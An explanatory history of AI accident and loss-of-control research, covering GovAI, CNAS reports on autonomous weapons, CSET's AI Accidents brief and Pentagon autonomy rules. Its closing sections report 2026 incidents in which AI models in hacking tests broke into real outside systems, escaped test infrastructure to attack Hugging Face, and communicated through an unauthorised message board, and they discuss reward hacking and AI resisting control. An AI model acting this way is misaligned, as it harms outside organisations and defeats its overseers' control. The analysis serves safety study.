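Dafoe's group, which took the name Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, was small when the agenda came out. In a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he spoke of almost a dozen people, while the annual report from GovAI (2018) listed five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. Philanthropists funded the group, which produced more than ten pieces of work, including Ding's study of China's AI strategy and a widely reported paper on malicious uses of AI.

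In 2021 GovAI left Oxford and became an independent non-profit. Dafoe moved to DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel, whom he had thanked in the agenda, took over the centre. Because GovAI was independent, it survived when Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after years of friction between the institute and the university's philosophy faculty.

Work on the subject continued at Oxford. Robert Trager, whom Dafoe had also thanked, became a leader of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Velasco and Trager (2025) wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* with contributors from GovAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutes. This kind of collaboration is close to what Dafoe had hoped for, although the memo is about organising summits rather than controlling superintelligence.

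### Teaching, later agendas and contributors

AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for people who wanted to enter the field, assigned the agenda's chapters on international security and ideal governance in its fourth week and provided an audio version. In the agenda, Dafoe also recommended a syllabus on AI and international security that Zwetsloot wrote for GovAI, which was meant for newcomers from both AI and international relations.

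No single document replaced the agenda. Dafoe's follow-up essay, *AI governance* (September 2020), placed superintelligence beside two other ways of thinking about AI, as an ecology of many competing systems and as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Later agendas covered smaller areas in more depth. In 2024 Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and their colleagues listed open problems in technical AI governance, such as how to verify what a developer is doing. Sarma and colleagues proposed a research programme on forecasting, a topic Dafoe had covered in two pages and an appendix. This suggests that the field had grown too large for one person to survey, which Dafoe had partly wanted.

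Many of the people whom Dafoe thanked later gained considerable influence:

- **AI companies:** Dario Amodei and Chris Olah helped to found Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike and Holden Karnofsky later joined them. Miles Brundage spent six years at OpenAI before he left to work on independent auditing of AI companies.
- **Government:** Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving took senior posts at Britain's AI Security Institute.
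- **Policy research:** Toner and Zwetsloot went to Georgetown's CSET, and Zwetsloot later founded an organisation that places technology experts in the US government.

Several people who had helped Dafoe think about races later worked for companies that were racing each other. Amodei runs one of these companies, and in September 2026 he published an essay called *We must pace the frontier*. Amodei and Olah had already co-written a paper on AI safety in 2016, and Dafoe thanked them for helping to shape his ideas, so the agenda should not be credited with Amodei's views.

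## Two reports on military accidents and loss of control

Dafoe distinguished AI systems that fail because they are "too dumb" from those that are dangerous because they are "too clever". Two reports from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) are mostly about the first kind, and about why armed forces might lose control of them anyway. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016), a former Pentagon official, examined weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. He assumed that they would work properly most of the time and asked what would happen when they did not, leaving aside whether they were legal or moral. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, extended the question to AI in general, synthetic biology and other new military technologies.

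### Normal accidents

Scharre built his argument on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads quickly to the next, leaving nobody time to work out what is wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can survive a lot of confusion, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers understand how it can fail. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

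At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. As the reactor heated up, it shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

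Scharre found similar features in other accidents:

| Date | Accident | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | Apollo 13 | An oxygen tank exploded, and it took 17 minutes to trace the strange instrument readings to their source | None |
| January 1986 | Space shuttle Challenger | A seal failed | 7 |
| February 2003 | Space shuttle Columbia | Falling foam insulation damaged the shuttle | 7 |
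| June 2009 | Air France Flight 447 | Frozen speed sensors switched off the autopilot, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that was flying normally | 228 |
| May 2010 | Stock market "flash crash" | Trading programs reacted to one another, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes | None |
| March 2011 | Fukushima nuclear plant | Waves of over 40 feet topped 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of 13 backup generators | No immediate radiation deaths |

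His main military example is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a Patriot's computer misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly failed, as such equipment had in exercises. The operator trusted the computer and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's two crew members. The Army then put its Patriots on standby, but on 2 April one battery's system showed an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The battery's crew brought the system to "ready" without realising that it would then fire automatically. It launched a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

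The Patriots fired on only 11 targets in that war, and two were friendly aircraft, which is a terrible record. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 batteries, so a Patriot could have made this mistake millions of times. Scharre used this to show that a low failure rate can be misleading. A weapon that wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 encounters sounds safe, but over a million encounters it would attack about 100.

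### One flaw in many weapons

Scharre defined a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before somebody corrects it. This potential depends on the weapon's warhead, range, speed, ammunition and time operating without supervision. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them, can stay in the air for over two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in their targeting software, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

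Scharre defines loss of control as any situation in which an autonomous system stops behaving as its operator intended. This definition is broad enough to include a single stray missile, even if the crew can switch off the launcher a second later. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt. The last criterion is close to Scharre's delay between failure and correction.

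Scharre worried most about a flaw that makes every copy of a program fail at once, whereas people err in different ways. The Congressional Research Service later described the same danger to Congress. Suppose (the numbers are not Scharre's) that a force has 1,000 weapons, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, one weapon fails per day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If every failure comes from a shared flaw, all 1,000 weapons fail together on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The average is the same in both cases, so a commander who looks only at the failure rate will miss the difference. An enemy who discovers the shared flaw can also choose when the weapons fail.

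Scharre probably overestimated how much human operators vary. Soldiers share training, orders and screens, and Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" across Patriot crews. One update can also fix a shared software flaw in every copy, but only after someone notices it.

Scharre proposed keeping a person in the loop, so that the weapon waits for human approval before each attack. People had not prevented either Patriot accident, but they stopped the system afterwards. A Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. Scharre compared the operator to the circuit breakers that suspend trading when share prices fall too fast. Regulators can impose such pauses on stock markets, but no one has that authority over two armies whose machines start fighting each other, and he feared the result could be a "flash war".

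Scharre accepted that human approval is sometimes too slow. At least 30 countries already had defensive weapons that could fire at incoming rockets and missiles without approval, while a person watched and could intervene. For most other purposes he recommended combining people with machines, as in "centaur" chess, where a human and a computer play as a team. That example is weaker now, because the best chess programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. Scharre noted that people already added nothing in very fast games, and he expected the same to become true of slower ones.

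### The high-reliability objection

Some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control to find out how, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. These organisations train constantly, treat near-misses as warnings and let junior staff stop an operation that looks unsafe. Armed forces could perhaps learn to handle autonomous weapons, as carrier crews learned to land jets on a moving deck at night.

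Scharre took this objection seriously. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher*, it began an inspection programme called SUBSAFE, and it has since lost only the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. But Scharre pointed out that American submariners are a small and unusual group. The Soviet and Russian submarine fleets had many more accidents, and he thought SUBSAFE's standards would be effectively impossible to impose on every service in every country that might buy autonomous weapons.

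He also doubted that armed forces had managed even nuclear weapons well. In 1979 American officers briefly believed a Soviet attack was under way because someone had left a training tape in a computer. In 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm, of 2,200 missiles. In 2007 a B-52 flew across the United States with six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know were aboard. The political scientist Scott Sagan had tested both theories against the Cold War record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's.

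The objection is still stronger than Scharre allowed. He presented Challenger and Fukushima as failures that nobody had anticipated, but engineers had warned against launching the shuttle in cold weather, and the owner of the Fukushima plant had estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could top its defences. Better organisations might have prevented both accidents. Any possible accident will eventually happen given unlimited time, so knowing that accidents are inevitable gives little idea of how many to expect, and losing one submarine every three years is very different from losing one in half a century.

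The best reply is that militaries cannot practise against tactics that an enemy is hiding for a real war. Highly reliable organisations improve through practice, and a carrier's crew can launch aircraft thousands of times a year in peacetime. But a weapon might pass every test and then fail on its first day in combat, under conditions the tests did not include.

### Why superiority may not bring security

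Danzig accepted that the United States had good reasons to want better technology than its rivals. His objection was to the belief that this would make the country safe. Danzig's argument runs as follows:

1. The newest military technologies are complex, opaque and likely to interact with one another, so accidents, unexpected behaviour and sabotage will sometimes put them beyond their owners' control.
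2. Military superiority protects a country mainly by deterring attacks. It cannot deter accidents, because nobody decides to have one.
3. Other countries almost always acquire a new technology soon after its invention, and many will spend less on safety than the United States does.
4. As more countries use these technologies, there are more ways for something to go wrong, and a virus or a faulty AI system that escapes in one country can harm another.
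5. The pursuit of superiority should therefore be expected to increase the risk of losing control.

The argument depends heavily on its third step. If rivals copy American inventions, each new American weapon adds to the danger from abroad. If they would have built the same weapons anyway, American restraint would prevent few of their accidents. The argument would then support safer design and cooperation, which Danzig recommended, but not a slower pace. He also conceded that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, so he could say whether they were rising or falling but not whether they outweighed the benefits of superiority.

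Danzig explained some of his examples in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). In 1914 the great powers had railways, telegraphs and elaborate plans for mobilising huge armies, and each feared that the others would be ready first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also attacking France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Germany had kept a separate plan for war in the east, but the general staff stopped updating it in 1913. The leaders lost control partly because they had given up this alternative when they could still have maintained it. This fits Danzig's warning that safeguards become extremely expensive, and perhaps impossible, once people depend on a technology. He thought the insecurity of modern computer networks had already shown this.

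Nuclear weapons also surprised their makers. Breaking Defense gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll that contaminated more than 600 people. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

The two CNAS reports differ most clearly on the value of keeping a human in the loop. Scharre treated this person as the main safeguard, while Danzig judged the benefit to be "little and declining". Commanders now get most of their information from sensors and software, so the person who approves an attack is often checking a machine's conclusion against data from the same machine.

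Each is right about a different type of decision. When a weapon fires many times, a person who sees the first mistake can prevent the rest, as happened with the Patriots. But if an AI system wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid, a president who believes it and retaliates may not be able to correct the error. Geist and Lohn worried about AI advice in a nuclear crisis for much the same reason.

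### Planning for accidents with rivals

Danzig wanted the Pentagon to shift some effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. He wanted engineers to design systems that fail less destructively and recover more easily. He also recommended more "red teams", groups of outsiders who look for weaknesses, and built-in limits such as the shutdown date in Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Such a limit may achieve little, however. Stuxnet spread to computers around the world and was public knowledge by 2010, two years before it was due to shut down.

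Danzig's report reproduces the checklist that Jason Matheny used at IARPA before starting new programmes. Besides the question about regret that Matheny described at Harvard, it asks:

- How long would a major rival need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it, and how long would a well-funded terrorist group need?
- How might a foreign intelligence service misinterpret the programme?
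- Can researchers develop a defence before, or alongside, the means of attack?

The question about foreign intelligence is unusual for a research agency because answering it means counting a rival's mistaken fear as a drawback of the programme. Geist and Lohn had warned about the danger of such fear in the case of hidden missile launchers.

Danzig's most demanding proposal was for the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own technology. He suggested agreed systems for reporting accidents, shared controls, joint emergency plans, norms and treaties. The United States had set a precedent in 1991, when it began paying to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union because a stolen Russian warhead would have threatened Americans too. Danzig told Breaking Defense that Cold War arms control had been slow and imperfect but had made the world safer, and that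 the same approach could work for AI.

Safety methods for AI weapons can be difficult to share because they often make the weapons more effective. Methods that stop an AI system from misidentifying aircraft would also help it shoot down the right ones, whereas a lock on a warhead does not improve its aim. Countries can more easily share warnings, accident reports and emergency contacts, which reveal less about how a weapon works. A later CNAS commentary (2022) called on the United States and China to reduce the "existential threats posed by AI accidents", although by then about nine in ten American adults saw China as a competitor or an enemy.

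Danzig has since put more emphasis on speed. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI but did need to "get out of bed". This is consistent with the 2018 report, which never advised the United States to fall behind, but it shows how easily someone who holds both views can be heard mainly on one.

### General AI in the two reports

Neither argument depends on general AI or superintelligence. Scharre mentioned general AI only in a footnote. He wrote that such a system might in theory understand the wider context and adapt to new situations, which existing autonomous systems could not do, but that it would bring "other potentially more serious challenges", for which he referred readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2019 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising", according to a summary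 by CNAS (2019). He thought the real danger was that countries would rush to deploy unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race.

The executive summary of Danzig's report does not mention general AI or superintelligence. According to Breaking Defense, Danzig saw a hostile military AI as an extreme case and ordinary error as far more likely. He said that "error is as important as malevolence."

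Others have applied his argument to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) borrows his title, calling the development of superintelligence an extreme case of "technology roulette" as long as experts disagree about whether anyone could control it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also cites him. His argument applies well to superintelligence, since a country that wins the race gains nothing if it cannot control what it has built. The remedies are a poor fit because emergency planning assumes that somebody will be able to recover, and Scharre's fail-safe assumes that the operator can still shut the system down.

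This evidence is limited in the same way as the Belfer study's nuclear history, because none of the machines in these accidents had goals of its own. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that war could make loss of control more likely, because armed forces might deploy poorly controlled AI where people would struggle to notice and fix its mistakes. It acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about how conflict affects this risk.

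### Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons

In November 2012, before Scharre wrote his report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could cause "unintended engagements". Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, according to his New York Times speaker biography. His report took this term from the directive, so similarities between the two are not evidence that the report changed policy.

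The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, although people often assume that it does. It also requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases do not need this approval.

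Officials disagreed about how long to keep requiring human approval. In his slides, Scharre (2018) quoted General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep people involved in decisions to kill. He also quoted Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, who had warned in 2016 that less constrained rivals would gain a fundamental advantage.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept its main structure. The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to support the reviews. It exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from the special approval process. Scharre had suggested in 2016 that such vehicles might need a limited ability to defend themselves, even after losing contact with their operators. The exemption is narrower than his suggestion because an operator must still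 be able to intervene. By 2023 the armed forces were also planning to use many more drones, which is enough to explain the exemption even if Scharre's report had no influence.

His reasoning also reached people who wanted much stricter rules. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) asked diplomats in Geneva whether giving targeting decisions to machines would cause more accidents. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, which argues for a ban, cites the danger of very fast attacks on friendly forces as a reason for armies to keep a human fail-safe.

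By 2026 the dispute had moved to general-purpose models. The Pentagon awarded contracts to several language model developers in 2025. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Trump administration then pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions that barred Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused in February 2026, arguing that current models were not reliable enough, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports Anthropic on the technical point, concluding that even the most advanced models have critical reliability and safety gaps when someone is trying to make them fail.

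The 2023 directive was still in force during this dispute, but it is a department policy, so a Secretary of Defense can change it without a vote in Congress. Because the directive governs weapons, it largely excludes language models that only advise a commander or select which reports the commander sees, even though Danzig had warned that human control was weakest in those uses.

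## Georgetown's work on AI accidents, 2019 to 2022

Scharre and Danzig wrote mainly about armed forces. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET, a think tank that opened in 2019, asked similar questions about power grids, hospitals and factories as well as weapons. Their main publication on the subject is *AI Accidents*, a July 2021 policy brief by Zachary Arnold, a research fellow, and Helen Toner, the center's director of strategy. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that modern machine learning was powerful but fragile, and that governments, companies and armies were about to build it into systems that people's lives depend on.

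Arnold and Toner saw reasons to expect more accidents from AI than from the space shuttle or nuclear power. AI would be everywhere, so it would have far more opportunities to fail, and people tend to stop checking software that usually works. Flawed systems might also stay in use for a long time. Airlines and stock exchanges still use COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and Arnold and Toner thought the models of 2020 could last for decades. Companies usually replace chatbots within a year or two, but models inside industrial equipment may stay in use for decades.

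Much of the brief consists of twelve fictional scenarios, most based on real events. They can show how an accident might happen, but not how often to expect one.

### Three kinds of failure

Arnold and Toner sorted accidents with a scheme that Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others on DeepMind's safety team had published in 2018:

- **Robustness failure:** the system malfunctions when it receives abnormal or unexpected inputs.
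- **Specification failure:** the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended.
- **Assurance failure:** people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is running.

One accident can involve all three, and repairing one fault may leave the others in place. In a pair of scenarios, a power company's software shuts down several plants because an engineer has accidentally fed it false data. A year later, the company is using a new version that discards such data. The new version's instructions do not mention wear and tear, so during a heat wave a few months after that, it runs the turbines so hard to increase profit that dozens break.

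### Phantom missile launches

In the brief's most alarming scenario of a robustness failure, US Strategic Command has a missile defence system called Global Eye, which can launch interceptors on its own if it is highly certain that it has detected an attack. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon, which the software classifies as a series of missile launches, and it fires interceptors. Chinese radar picks them up, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike.

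Machine learning systems are especially likely to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, a problem known as distributional shift. If Global Eye's training data included few examples of such glare, its stated certainty may mean very little. The altered panda picture in JASON's report shows that a network can assign near-certainty to a wrong answer. Requiring high certainty before a launch therefore gives the least protection in situations nobody anticipated.

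Even a tiny error rate would be dangerous in a system that runs continuously. Suppose (the numbers are not from the brief) that Global Eye checks each of 30 sensors once a second and wrongly reports a launch once in a billion checks. It would make about 946 million checks and produce roughly one false alarm a year.

Arnold and Toner based the scenario partly on the 1983 false alarm that Petrov doubted, which was caused by sunlight on clouds. They also drew on the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In the scenario, no person has to approve the launch. The United States later promised to keep humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. That promise would not clearly prevent such a launch, because American interceptors do not carry nuclear warheads.

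In Tadjdeh's *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, published in *National Defense* magazine, Toner named robustness as a top concern for the military. Armed forces also face enemies who will deliberately look for unfamiliar inputs. In another scenario, insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting program and work out which painted patterns will mislead it. They put "enemy" patterns on school buses, and analysts who trust the software order strikes that kill 140 children. This is an attack rather than an accident, but it exploits the same weakness that the glare exposed.

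### The factory that destroyed its machines

A specification failure can occur even when the software works exactly as written. In the brief's example, a chip manufacturer uses a program called Optimizr to run its factory. Managers give it high-level goals, and it runs thousands of simulations a minute to find the best way to meet them. They tell it to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line that quarter. Optimizr sends strange commands to the six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million, and they overheat and melt. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts and has no unplanned outages, but the company goes bankrupt.

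Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of short introductions for policymakers, explain such failures by distinguishing three specifications. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, here a productive factory. The *design specification* is the goal the designer writes down, here fewer unplanned outages. The *revealed specification* is what the system actually does. The designer hopes all three will match, but the written goal is nearly always a simplified substitute for the real one.

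In an example with invented numbers, normal operation causes three unplanned outages a quarter and ruined machines cause none. A program that only counts outages would rate ruining the machines above running them. The managers could add a penalty for damage. If the machines are worth $600 million in total, a penalty of more than 0.005 outages per million dollars of damage would make destroying them the worse option. But each correction closes only the loopholes that somebody has thought of, so Optimizr could still, for example, stop the line every afternoon and record each stoppage as planned.

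The scenario is less plausible than it first appears, because Optimizr exploits a mechanical flaw that nobody knew about, and a simulation based on the factory's plans would probably not include it. One model for the story was a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy, which learned to pause Tetris forever just before it lost. Unlike a factory controller, a game program can try every button without consequences.

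Rudner and Toner also worried more about slow, subtle errors than about spectacular cheating, which engineers usually notice in testing. They described a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from the CVs of people Amazon had already hired, mostly men, and the engineers took months to find that it gave lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

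Rudner and Toner described one remedy, training a system on people's judgements instead of a fixed formula. In an experiment, people repeatedly watched two clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of these choices, the robot could do a backflip. A year after their paper, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. Rudner and Toner had concluded that machine learning would suit only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings" until researchers got much better at conveying complex goals. The technique did not solve that problem, but it worked well enough for companies to sell general-purpose chatbots.

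### The autopilot that overrode its pilots

In the third scenario, an airliner is descending into Dallas when faulty wiring disturbs its heading indicator. The autopilot responds by banking hard. The pilots pull on the controls, but a feature called "smart stabilization" softens sudden movements to keep them from destabilising the aircraft. The plane crashes into a hotel, killing hundreds.

The bad sensor reading is a robustness problem, and the assurance failure is that the pilots know something is wrong but cannot take over. Arnold and Toner drew on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after automatic software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. They acknowledged in the brief that this software did not use machine learning.

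The overview of CSET's *Key Concepts* series defines assurance more narrowly, as whether human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. Rudner and Toner explain why this is difficult by comparing a simple model with a deep neural network. The simple model might predict someone's salary by multiplying their age by one number and their years of schooling by another. If the first number is much larger, anyone can see that age matters more to the prediction. A deep neural network has millions or billions of such numbers, and few of them correspond to anything as simple as age. One technique highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer, and has shown that a network recognised a sailboat partly by the sea around it. The technique cannot show whether the network will be right about the next picture. Rudner and Toner suggested using simpler models where possible,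 but the industry mostly ignored this advice.

In the last few seconds of the flight, the pilots needed a way to switch the software off, and understanding it would not have helped them. An off switch is also not enough if nobody uses it. In another scenario, software suddenly sends ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out well before.

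### Five risk factors

Arnold and Toner expected severe accidents to be more likely under five conditions:

- **Competitive pressure** leads organisations to use faulty systems or skimp on testing. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus.
- **Complexity** makes it hard to predict how an error in one part will affect the others.
- **Speed** lets a system do damage before anyone knows there is a problem.
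- **Untrained or distracted users** trust the system too much or stop paying attention.
- **Many copies** of one model can spread a single flaw across a whole fleet of cars.

The points about complexity and speed come from normal accident theory and Scharre's work, both of which Arnold and Toner cite. Scharre had also warned about identical copies. Arnold and Toner's point about users was newer. They wrote that a simple question-and-answer interface could make a complicated, error-prone tool look easy to use. Their example was a voice assistant, but the description fits the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people began using after 2022.

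### The sentence about resisting control

The brief does not discuss superintelligence. Arnold and Toner came closest just before the autopilot scenario, where they wrote, "An AI system might even actively resist being controlled". They added that designers might build in this resistance, or that the system might learn it as a strategy during training. The scenario illustrates only built-in resistance, since engineers designed the stabilisation feature on purpose. None of the twelve scenarios shows learned resistance, which is one of the main fears about superintelligence.

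One explanation is that Arnold and Toner were writing for officials who would have stopped reading at the word "superintelligence". Toner knew the argument. Dafoe had thanked her in the Oxford agenda, and two months after the brief came out she joined the board of OpenAI, a company founded to build general AI. The brief also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of AI to a genie that gives people exactly what they ask for. Russell's essay was about highly capable machines that might irreversibly harm humanity, but Arnold and Toner used the line to introduce the problem of social media feeds.

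In September 2024, Toner told a Senate subcommittee that policy debates often treated human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while the leading companies were seriously trying to build it. She said many people in those companies believed it could, at worst, lead to human extinction.

The other explanation is that the authors thought existing systems were the more pressing problem. They say so in the brief, which notes that AI had already caused false arrests and fatal car crashes. In an April 2025 essay, Toner recalled that saying human-level AI might arrive before 2050 had once been a bold claim. An author who considered it bold in 2021 would have had good reason to write about power grids first.

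But Rudner and Toner's brief of December 2021 fits this second explanation poorly. They wrote that specification problems were unlikely to cause major harm while machine learning stayed in simple applications, but might "begin to bite" as systems became more advanced. So Toner was considering future systems, at least for this kind of failure. Neither she nor Arnold seems to have explained the omission publicly, but their intended audience probably accounts for much of it. Officials who read Arnold and Toner's brief therefore learned about software that was brittle, badly designed or followed instructions too literally, but saw no example of a capable system getting around the people in charge.

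### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems while their developers or a government agency were testing their ability to hack. The accounts in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, cover three sets of events:

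| Who ran the test | What happened | Was the model supposed to have internet access? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in environments built by an outside partner | Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in four incidents | No. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it by mistake |
| The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs | Yes |
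| OpenAI | Models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | No |

Specification failure fits these cases best. Anthropic's partner and AISI both used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic said in its first disclosure that the exercises did not prescribe a method. A human tester would normally understand that breaking into an unrelated company was still not allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and difficult tasks "without a safe exit". A model that cannot succeed honestly and has no approved way to give up may be able to score only by cheating.

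The incidents also involved failures of assurance. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 test records had missed the incident because the search did not cover that set of tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incidents as serious. Hugging Face had reported the attack on its systems to the police before it learned that OpenAI's models were responsible.

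Robustness is a poorer fit. The real internet was an unexpected environment for Anthropic's models, as the glare was for Global Eye, but Claude had evidence that its surroundings were real and discounted it, while Global Eye did not detect the glare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames "motivated reasoning", a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and a failure of operational security.

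The AISI tests are the most informative because the internet connection was deliberate, so a wrongly configured network cannot explain what the model did. Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in about a fifth of the runs. Anthropic's first search had found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. The two rates are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and internet access differed, but the gap shows that an accident rate in one setting may reveal little about the rate in another.

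The three-part scheme does not account for how capable a system is. Arnold and Toner mostly imagined fragile systems causing harm, in which case better performance would usually make people safer. The models of 2026 did harm because they were good at hacking. A weaker model with the same faults would have failed to break in, and making a model more reliable at its task would make this kind of accident worse.

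The scheme also concentrates on the AI system and leaves out the people who set up the test. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments from the same partner, a different kind of shared dependence from the many copies of one model that Arnold and Toner had warned about. The scheme also has no category for models that influence one another. OpenAI's account describes unauthorised communication and a message board that emerged, then came back after somebody wiped it.

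Two months after the brief, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) proposed a competing scheme that divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the dangers of the setting in which people use AI. Its first author, Dan Hendrycks, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. "Alignment" suits the break-ins better than "specification" because it covers a system's goals as well as the wording of its instructions. Anthropic also used "alignment" for the faults it found in Claude.

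Booth reports that observers called the OpenAI case the first real loss of control. That is fair if it means that nobody responsible was directing the models during the attack, but this is much milder than an AI system that nobody can stop, which is closer to what Arnold and Toner's sentence about learned resistance describes. Anthropic found recklessness in the first four cases it examined, but no attempt to hide it.

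### Incident reporting

Arnold and Toner recommended that the US government collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, spend more on safety research, develop standards and tests, and work with other countries. They considered reporting essential because engineers cannot fix failures they never hear about. They pointed to the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database and the centres through which companies share information about cyberattacks as models. They suggested that the government could offer confidentiality, set common standards for reports or make some reports compulsory.

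The public AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started and the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, was already collecting news reports of harm from AI. Arnold and Toner cited it throughout the brief and thanked McGregor for his comments. In 2023, CSET researchers published a method for classifying the harms in the database, which had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. Because it relies largely on news reports, it will miss most accidents that happen inside a company and almost all near misses.

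In 2024, other CSET researchers proposed combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports and reports from the public. Congress has not created such a system. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center in the Department of Homeland Security, the type of body that Arnold and Toner had named. Its main purpose would be to share information about threats and security flaws, not to learn from accidents.

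California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the law has two of the three parts of CSET's proposal.

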